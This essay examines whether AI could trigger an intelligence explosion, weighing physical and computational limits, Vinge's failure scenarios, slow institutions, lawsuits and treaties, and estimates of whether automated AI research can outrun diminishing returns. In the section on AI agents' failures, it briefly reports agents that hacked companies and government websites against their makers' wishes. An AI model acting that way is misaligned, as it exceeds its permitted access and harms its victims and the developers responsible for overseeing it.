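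Chollet was right that making models bigger was not enough. The Decoder reports that scores on the test he built to expose machines' narrowness barely moved until models began to adapt to each problem while working on it. A specialised version of OpenAI's o3 then matched human performance on the test. General-purpose systems now also write software and help to solve open problems in mathematics, so it is no longer plausible that AI can only ever be a collection of separate tricks.

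Machines might still have to learn many skills one at a time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. The paper looks hard for such bottlenecks and concludes that they would slow an explosion but not prevent it. Ord suspects that even unlimited computing power might not be enough in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the results. That would make progress uneven, but machines that are good at AI research could begin Good's loop even if they lag in other fields.

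### Perfect play and impossible problems

In some activities, nobody can improve beyond a certain point. Hutter gave the example of noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that no intelligence can beat. Chess has one too, but finding it takes so much computing that machines can only get closer to perfect play. He also helped to devise a score between 0 and 1 for general intelligence, based on an agent's expected success in all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Because the score has an upper limit, intelligence measured this way cannot explode.

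But Hutter noted that one can turn a score I into 1/(1 − I). Then 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite, although the agents haven't changed. Ord gives the practical example of a machine whose reliability rises to 100%. Its average time between failures rises to infinity, but it has only stopped making mistakes at certain tasks. The importance of a limit therefore depends on how much more a being near the top of the scale could do than a person can, rather than on whether the scale has a top. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the top, but could not rule it out.

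Walsh found firmer limits in the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. Turing proved this in 1936 for the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Other problems are solvable but take too long. If each extra item on a list doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time.

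Yampolskiy replied that a machine could be superintelligent without solving unsolvable problems, because plenty of solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. He also suggested quantum computing as a way around the limits, but this argument is weaker because quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems either.

Hard problems are hard for people too, and machines can surpass people without solving them perfectly. The best chess programs still cannot play perfectly, but no human can beat them. Walsh acknowledged that most results about hardness concern the worst cases and that AI often uses shortcuts, although those also have limits. His argument would rule out an intelligence explosion only if designing a better AI were itself a problem with no good shortcut, and he did not show that it is.

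### How much room physics leaves

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. For one bit it is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The table compares this minimum with Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, and with the brain, using Kurzweil's estimate of its computing power. A single operation on a chip can erase many bits, so the last column assumes a thousand per operation, which is only a rough guess. An "operation" in a brain is also not the same as one on a chip.

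| | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Times the minimum for 1 bit | Times the minimum for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 10¹⁵ | 700 watts | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 240 million | 240,000 |
| Human brain | 10¹⁶ | 20 watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules | 700,000 | 700 |

Even on the less generous assumption, chips could become about 240,000 times more efficient before they reached Landauer's limit. That is about eighteen doublings, which would take some 28 years at the historical rate Walsh cited of one doubling every 19 months.

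A gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run 1.4 million H100s if none of it went to cooling. Together they would do about as many operations per second as 140,000 brains. At the limit, the same gigawatt would match 35 billion brains, several times the number of people alive. The limit applies only to erasing information, so reversible computers, which erase almost nothing, could in principle go beyond it.

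These figures measure computing power, and Moravec's forecast showed that computing power can arrive long before anyone knows how to build intelligence with it. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, Hippke used that gap to argue for a lower ceiling on intelligence. He assumed that reversible computing is impractical and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. A few extra points of intelligence might then take ten times the power, and further progress would require too much power to reach a singularity.

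One reader replied that some twenty-year-olds are already exceptionally intelligent, and that their brains have used only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy since birth, which costs a few hundred dollars at household electricity prices. Hippke objected that evolution had spent millions of years preparing those brains. The reader answered that the human genome holds about 700 megabytes, and that the physical minimum energy needed to write this down is a few trillionths of a joule. Hippke's point matters to engineers, who have to find a good design before they can use it, but the resources the search takes don't limit how intelligent the result can be.

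Hippke also suggested that intelligence might level off a little above that of the cleverest people, perhaps at an IQ of 210. Nobody can exclude this, but it would be quite a coincidence, because human brains evolved from a narrow range of biological materials and under selection for many traits besides intelligence. Another reader pointed out that runaway growth in intelligence could stop after only ten doublings beyond human level, a factor of about a thousand, and still count as a singularity.

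If the ceiling is close, something other than the physics of computation probably sets it. Ord lists several limits that machines could reach much sooner, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a shortage of training data and flaws in whichever AI starts the process. The first two might hold only until someone found a replacement for silicon or neural networks. Different starting points could also lead to different ceilings, so one intelligence explosion might stop at a level that another would pass.

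## Stopped from outside: failed software, war, law and slow adoption

Even if intelligence has plenty of room to grow, people might never build the machines that would take it further. Vinge explored this possibility in a talk in San Francisco in February 2007. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. But the talk was part of a series on long-term thinking, and nobody can plan for a future beyond human understanding, so he described futures in which planning would still make sense.

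### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge thought the singularity might plausibly never arrive because people would never work out how to "do the software". Computers would grow more powerful, but programmers couldn't use the extra power. He pointed to huge projects at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control that had never worked. In his scenario, such projects get bigger and fail more badly until customers abandon them and write off the money. Customers then stop buying the newest chips, because nobody can write programs that need them. Chip makers slow down, although no law of physics forces them to. Research on new materials stagnates for lack of faster computers, and the singularity still hasn't arrived by 2040.

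Vinge (2005) had given programmers an earlier version of this scenario, with a rule he called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Vinge's rule is that the effectiveness of the best possible software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness. A thousandfold improvement adds three times that amount, and a millionfold improvement adds six times. Thorstad later described much the same pattern in chess and weather forecasting, and Ord's objection about scales applies here too.

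Most of the symptoms Vinge listed for an Age of Failed Dreams are missing in 2026. He expected software to remain the work of software engineers. Engineers are still in charge, but AI agents now write and edit entire files for them. *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) questioned one of the bolder claims about these agents. Nobody would have made such a claim in Vinge's scenario, but the paper also stressed that claims like it need independent evaluation.

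Large software projects have kept failing. The British government dismantled a national programme for health records in 2011 after spending billions of pounds on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. But customers kept buying computers despite these failures. Nvidia's yearly sales to data centres rose from about $15 billion in its 2023 financial year to $115 billion in its 2025 financial year.

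AI agents have also failed in ways that are not on Vinge's list. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes agents that hacked companies and government websites. Vinge imagined automation that could not cope with its task, such as a faulty flight control system that sends a dozen aircraft to the same point. The hacking agents were capable enough, but they did things their makers did not want. Customers or courts may lose patience with such agents, but these failures are hardly evidence that nobody can write the necessary software.

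Processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, almost stopped rising around 2005, about when Vinge had suggested in 1993 that hardware progress might level off. The cause was heat, not the design complexity Vinge had blamed. Chip makers responded by putting more processors side by side, which happens to suit neural networks. Vinge also expected very large databases that no software could properly exploit, but companies now train language models on such collections. His scenario could still happen if AI stopped improving, but it would start from a much more advanced position than he imagined.

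### Three futures without a singularity

Vinge then asked what would happen to a civilisation that survived the Age of Failed Dreams. He drew its possible futures on a graph of population against the power of the largest single energy source, covering 50,000 years into the past and future. The line begins with fewer than a hundred thousand people, each supplying about 0.3 kilowatts. The Black Death is barely visible at this scale as the line rises through one-megawatt steam engines to 13-gigawatt power plants.

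Vinge called the bleakest future "A Return to MADness", after mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in return. Environmental stress, which a singularity might have cured, drives countries back into a nuclear standoff. They fight a nuclear war one "bad afternoon", and the survivors return to the Stone Age and gradually die out. Vinge was sceptical of some of the gloomiest claims about nuclear winter, but he could think of no other threat in which people had applied so much genius to their own destruction.

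In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around three billion, and education, hope and good communication make people wiser. Vinge wanted research into extending human life, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would have a personal stake in the distant future. A slower pace would also give them time to make discoveries that nobody had yet had time for.

Vinge considered "The Wheel of Time" the most probable of the three scenarios. In it, disasters repeatedly cause civilisation to collapse, and it recovers each time with help from archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools. He admitted that we know almost nothing about how deep or long such collapses would be, except that the worst could kill everyone. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and launch costs cut to a tenth of their level or less to make them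 feasible.

Of these futures, only extinction rules out a singularity for good. In the Wheel of Time, each recovery gives people another chance to build thinking machines, perhaps with the help of old manuals. Even for the Golden Age scenario, Vinge thought it reasonable to expect humanity to become something greater within 20,000 or 50,000 years.

A smaller war could interrupt AI without ending civilisation. In his 2005 talk, Vinge warned that semiconductors had become a possible single point of failure, because the same few kinds of part were in everything and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy them. Factories in Taiwan now make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could also cut off the supply for years while other countries built replacement factories. Existing data centres elsewhere could keep running.

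War can also speed up technology. During the Second World War, Good worked at Bletchley Park, where the British used Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to break German codes. A government that expected AI to decide a war would probably pay for more of it.

### People and institutions set the pace

Even without a disaster, a society can hold back a technology by being slow to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

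Kapoor and colleagues contrast their view with two others. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove any obstacle between a new ability and its effects. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want to make the technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues think the first group ignores real obstacles, while the second is good at finding them but too willing to leave them in place.

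Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to one day, patients would still wait eight years, only a third less than before. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as the start of the analysis, because people can also change how they test drugs, for instance by using more computer simulation. AI could also help without shortening trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so better candidates could greatly increase the number that succeed.

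*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in fields where mistakes can kill, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Its example of a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, shows why hospitals have good reason to be slow. The program seemed accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

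Slow institutions are a serious obstacle to Kurzweil's version of the singularity. If hospitals, schools and courts take thirty years to adopt each advance, daily life could still look familiar in 2045, however clever the machines are. Slow institutions matter much less to Good's version, because the laboratories that build AI are also among the first to use it, and they don't need a regulator's approval to let it rewrite their training code. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect them mainly by slowing their sales, which would leave them less money for chips.

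Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss Good's loop either, and they plan to test it regularly. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for them.

The disagreement with the company heads is partly about whether institutions would stay slow if the rewards for speed became enormous. A hospital loses little by waiting a few years to adopt a slightly better program, but it would face far more pressure if patients could fly abroad for a cure. New companies also have no old departments to reorganise. But Kapoor and colleagues note that people still resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, so a large benefit doesn't guarantee quick acceptance.

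### Does society restrain itself?

In his 2012 chapter, Modis described society as a "super species" that protects itself from runaway trends, often without anybody intending it. His main example was deaths on American roads. The yearly toll rose exponentially until the mid-1920s, then stayed around 24 per 100,000 people for about sixty years, although the number of cars, their speed and the traffic laws changed enormously. In the 1960s, when deaths were unusually high, Ralph Nader campaigned for safer cars. Modis wrote that if Nader had not done it, "someone else would have", or an accidental discovery might have had the same effect.

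An explanation like this can fit any outcome. A rise in deaths can be taken as a sign that pressure for safety is building, and a fall as society's response, through some hidden mechanism if nobody campaigned. Modis attributed the fall in the death rate after 1980 to people flying instead of driving. But Americans drove almost twice as far in 2010 as in 1980, while road deaths fell from over 22 per 100,000 people to under 11. Society had evidently been able to do much better than 24 deaths per 100,000, so the long plateau looks more like slow regulation than wise self-protection.

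Modis's forecast for AIDS is better evidence because he made it in advance. But epidemics level off for ordinary reasons, such as most of the people at high risk already being infected and others changing their behaviour, so a correct forecast of the ceiling doesn't show that a collective instinct caused it.

Nuclear power is Modis's closest example to AI. It spread much faster in the 1970s than coal, oil or gas had at the same stage, and Modis suggested that environmentalists were really reacting to this pace. Protests, accidents and rising costs then held it back for decades. Its share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. So societies can restrain a powerful technology for a long time, whatever the cause.

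But a nuclear power station takes years to build, stands where everyone can see it, and produces the same electricity as other power stations. Countries also disagreed about nuclear power. Italy closed all its reactors, while France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. An intelligence explosion would need only one country to go ahead with AI, as France did with nuclear power.

Modis's idea can't tell us when a trend in AI will stop unless someone specifies beforehand what level of harm or rate of growth would make society react.

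### Courts, pauses and treaties

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want a court order against further development of the most advanced models, based on California's law against unfair business practices. They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could destroy civilisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, so the ban they seek would cover Good's loop.

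Eight states had sued OpenAI in October, and they too want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. In September, Florida had asked a judge to ban new OpenAI models without third-party approval (Downing, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). By mid-November no judge had granted any of these requests.

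OpenAI replied to Florida that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on 23 October that training had restarted after the company tightened security and barred internet access. The pause, which lasted about a month, is weak evidence against Musk's "point of no return", since a leading laboratory did stop training its most capable models, although it did not come close to abandoning the technology.

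Even if the non-profits won everything they asked for, the court order would bind only the companies they sued. Amazon, Microsoft and China's developers could carry on. If the best of these were nine months behind and kept up its pace, the most advanced AI in the world would start improving again after nine months. The delay could be longer if these developers had depended on copying the sued companies, or shorter if the sued companies' engineers moved to other companies.

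A national law would cover every company in the country, but foreign competition would remain. ABC News reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, partly to keep the United States ahead of China, and that a Congress under Democratic control may want to regulate them. Some chief executives have said they would support slower development so that safety measures can catch up, but each has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first. In March 2023, Musk and others signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. No leading laboratory did, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

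Vinge generalised from this kind of competition in 1993 when he argued that bans cannot work. He wrote that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", progress would continue. This assumes that whoever breaks a ban gains from it. A government that expected to lose control of a superhuman machine would have no reason to race for one, and might keep to a ban whatever its rivals did. Whether a ban could work therefore depends largely on whether governments come to see superhuman AI as a weapon they could use or as a danger to themselves.

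The record of earlier treaties is mixed. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and only nine have them today. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

An AI treaty could limit computing power, because the largest training runs need a great deal of electricity and huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make. But such a limit would become less effective as methods improve. Suppose superhuman AI would need a hundred times as much computing as the treaty allows, and better methods halve that requirement every year. Somebody could build it within the limit in less than seven years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than large training runs.

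Policing research thoroughly might also require advanced software. In 2005, Vinge described a future of "ubiquitous law enforcement", which he thought would require several more years of hardware progress and some spectacular, "malignant" improvements in software. A government that relied on such surveillance to prevent superhuman AI would have a strong reason to keep improving its own software.

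### Impossible or prevented?

After several decades, a world where the software had failed might look much like one where governments had banned it. In both, few people would make advanced chips, research budgets would be small, and machines would have stopped improving. Historians could tell them apart only by finding out whether progress stopped before or after the money and chips were cut off.

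A financial crash would be harder to interpret. If investors stopped paying for chips because AI could not do what the companies had promised, Vinge would have been right about the software. If they stopped because customers were slow to adopt models that worked, institutions would be the cause. Places that had adopted the models fully would help tell the two apart, because if AI still did little for them, slow adoption could not be the explanation.

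If a singularity is possible, preventing it takes work for as long as the knowledge survives, and the work gets harder as computing gets cheaper. Anyone who expects restraint to prevent it permanently is therefore predicting how every capable government and company will behave far into the future. If a worldwide ban had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. At 5% a year, the chance would be about 8%.

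## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Even if nobody outside stops AI research, Good's loop still has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two copies of the AI instead of one.

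Suppose the second doubling takes six papers, which two copies write in three months. The third takes eighteen papers, which four copies write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many as the one before, then every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

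### The equation

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here θ sets the pace, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment, and it is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

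Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = k · A^(1 − β + λ)

where k is a constant. This is Sandberg's growth equation with φ = 1 − β + λ. A runaway needs φ above 1, so λ has to be larger than β, and the ratio r = λ/β has to exceed 1.

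Suppose β is 0.5. If r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6 and the exponent is 1.1, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If r is 0.8, then λ is 0.4 and the exponent is 0.9, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. The table shows how long larger gains would take if the first doubling took six months.

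| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 7.0 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |
| A millionfold | 21 years | 10 years | 5.6 years |
| A billionfold | 49 years | 15 years | 6.5 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 7.5 years |

The long-run outcomes are different, but the first thousandfold gain takes less than twice as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2. A runaway can also be slow when r is above 1. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.5, growth at r = 1.2 would still reach infinity, but only after about 72 years.

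No real software could keep improving all the way to the end of the last column. In a later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. Near those limits r would have to fall towards zero, so even runaway growth would eventually level off, forming an S-curve.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

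The sceptics' best evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across the American economy and in most of the fields they examined. Epoch AI says their figures for the whole economy imply an r of about 0.32, while its own calculation gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling the research effort eventually makes the economy only about 25% more productive.

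But r can be above 1 even when research productivity is falling, as in Thorstad's example of computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep chips improving rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Moore's law implies that the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times over the same period, so companies got about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort. Forethought gives similar figures, about 5 for AI chips and 7 for computing hardware in general, but warns that both may be somewhat too high.

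Researchers can estimate r for software the same way, before machines take over the work. If effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. So if the number of researchers rises by 10% a year and efficiency by 14%, r is about 1.4.

Epoch AI's most detailed data came from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have strengthened the program by the same amount, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

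For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement, which it compared with the growth in the number of people publishing research. The table includes Forethought's summary of these estimates.

| Field | Estimate of r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | Playing strength for a given computing time |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 1.1 | Solving problems |
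| Image recognition | 1.4 | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Use of practice data |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | Solving problems |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four estimates above 1 is statistically significant. Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most because its data are much better. But a chess program is a small piece of software with a single, easily scored purpose. Image recognition is closer to today's AI, but that estimate measures the computing power needed to train a system, while the equation is about the computing power needed to run one.

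Forethought argued that the true figure for AI is probably higher, because these estimates leave out entirely new abilities and improvements that people make after a model's main training, such as better tools. It thought accounting for each omission might as much as double r, and its best guess was 1 to 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains had come while computing power was also growing. That range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it leaves the question open. Both adjustments are educated guesses. Davidson and Houlden also relied heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so their work doesn't provide an independent check.

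### Is it the researchers or the chips?

The most serious objection to runaway software progress is that research needs computing power as well as researchers. Testing a new idea for training a model takes chips and time. Dividing software progress by the growth in researchers therefore overstates the researchers' contribution, because it includes all the progress that extra chips made possible. Epoch AI noted that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complex ideas.

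An invented laboratory shows how much this can matter. Its software efficiency doubles twice a year while its research staff doubles once, so a simple division gives an r of 2. But its computing power also triples every year, which is about the current rate according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from another AI researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

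By this rule, the laboratory's total research input grows by about 1.26 doublings a year, not one, so r falls to about 1.6. If AI takes over the research and the number of chips stays fixed, only the labour grows. The laboratory then gets only 55% of that return, so r is effectively 0.87. An r below 1 implies a slowdown, but a forecaster who left out these corrections could expect a runaway from the same record of progress.

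The result also depends on how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. A mathematician can sometimes work out on paper that a method will fail, so nobody has to test it on a computer. But some questions can only be settled by experiment, and a thousand extra researchers would be waiting for the same chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. Kwa gives butter and margarine as an example of inputs that can replace each other, and left and right shoes as an example of inputs that can't.

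The next table applies a standard economic formula to a laboratory that adds researchers but no chips. Labour has a weight of 55%, as in Greenblatt's rule, which is the middle case.

| Number of researchers | Output if substitution is hard (σ = 0.5) | Output under Greenblatt's rule (σ = 1) | Output if substitution is easy (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.0 times | 3.5 times | 4.8 times |
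| 1,000 times as many | 2.2 times | 45 times | 320 times |
| A million times as many | 2.2 times | 2,000 times | 300,000 times |

If researchers are hard to substitute for chips, a million times as many researchers would achieve hardly more than ten times as many would. No amount of AI labour could then cause a runaway unless experiments also needed fewer chips. If substitution is easy, the shortage of chips barely matters. Nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research. Kwa estimated that it is at least 0.5 between writing code and the rest of a researcher's job, but that is little help in estimating it between researchers and chips.

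AI systems that do research also need the same chips as their experiments. Forethought estimated that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. A company that used all its chips to run copies would have none left to test the copies' ideas.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's main reply is that clever researchers need fewer experiments. AI could catch bugs before a run starts, choose the most promising ideas, stop a run as soon as its result is clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to. It could also focus on improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

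A laboratory can make much of this gain only once, while runaway progress requires continuing improvement. If half the laboratory's experiments currently fail because of bugs, eliminating the bugs would double the number of useful results, but it couldn't double them again.

More efficient software might provide that. If it halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. Whether this helps depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. That is encouraging, but it is easier to predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale than to find out which new method will work there. Forethought also acknowledged that researchers may have kept finding easy improvements partly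 because each new generation of hardware let them try new things. With a fixed number of chips, that source of easy improvements would run out.

If experiments needed less computing power, even a modest gain could make a runaway possible. In the invented laboratory, r was effectively 0.87 once the number of chips stopped increasing. If every tenfold rise in software efficiency allowed just 1.6 times as many equally useful experiments, r would rise to slightly above 1. A shortage of chips is therefore a good reason to doubt a runaway in software, but not to rule one out.

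Training time is another obstacle, since the largest runs last for months. Forethought suggested that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month run to twenty days and still have a tenfold gain left to make the model more powerful. Ability would then grow more slowly, because part of each gain would go into saving time. Runs also can't keep getting shorter forever if Ord is right that the time between generations has a minimum.

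An intelligence explosion that also improved chips and their production would ease the shortage of computing power. Epoch AI considers the conditions for runaway growth much easier to meet when both hardware and software improve than when only software does.

### AI's share of the work in 2026

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much research their own models do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's agents had completed without help about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 worth of AI a day.

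The 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI did. The rate could rise because the agents improved or because people learned which tasks to give them. It could also understate the improvement if people gave better agents harder work. OpenAI's data on experiments also have more than one possible explanation. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that the available computing power had risen too.

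Kwa estimated the effect at Anthropic, where staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI sped up nothing else. By the simplest formula, each researcher then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Because research also needs computing power, the overall speed-up is smaller, about 1.8 times by Greenblatt's rule.

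Kwa pointed out that some of the extra code may be longer than necessary or hardly worth writing, and gave examples from METR, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks are connected. His central guess for each researcher's gain was therefore 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

Kwa's colleagues later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did in the previous year and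 a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to the figure Kwa got from lines of code. Some of this agreement may be luck, since Kwa had to assume most of his exponents and METR called its 80% substantially uncertain. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

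Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR tried to repeat that trial with newer tools, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured benefit too low (METR, 2026). Their refusal also suggests that the tools had become much more useful.

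Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided evidence for both sides of the argument about chips in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, but also that computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both claims can be true if laboratories need large numbers of chips to discover the better algorithms.

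### A burst or a runaway?

None of this shows that r exceeds 1. When AI takes over more of the work, research effort rises, and progress speeds up whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The value of r determines what happens afterwards, as the next improvements become harder to find. A company could even replace all its researchers with equally productive machines without speeding up progress.

The burst could be enormous even without a runaway. If r = 0.8 and β = 0.5, as before, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by a thousand, the doubling time of software efficiency falls from six months to less than twelve days. Each later doubling takes 7% longer than the last, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a little over five months. If chips are scarce and Greenblatt's rule holds, the same gain takes about three years, compared with five years at today's pace.

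Someone who lived through the five-month burst might reasonably call it a singularity, although it would not be Good's runaway. METR's finding that progress has nearly doubled in speed is compatible with either side of the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks longer time horizons, which are also compatible with either side because they measure what models can do, not how much research it took to make them that capable.

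Estimating r would require measuring the effort behind successive doublings of efficiency. Suppose one doubling took the equivalent of 1,000 years of work by a skilled researcher, counting people and AI together. Then r would be about 1.3 if the next doubling took 1,700 years, and about 0.8 if it took 2,300. The measurement would have to cover several doublings, because a lucky discovery could let any one of them take unusually little work, and it would have to separate out the contribution of additional chips.

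AI laboratories have started to publish some of the necessary data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their computing power. Kaplan published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, a month after OpenAI published its own. If companies also disclosed how much computing each model needed, outsiders could calculate how quickly training was becoming more efficient. This calculation would miss improvements in later training, when models learn much of what they know about solving problems and writing code.

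A laboratory could test the bottleneck more directly by giving similar research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI help and computing power, then comparing how much each team improved a model's efficiency over several months. If teams with ten times as much AI help but the same number of chips did hardly any better, runaway progress through software alone would look unlikely. If they did several times better, the objection about chips would be much weaker.

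Some of the evidence may already exist. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw material it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

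## Which trends have slowed and which have sped up

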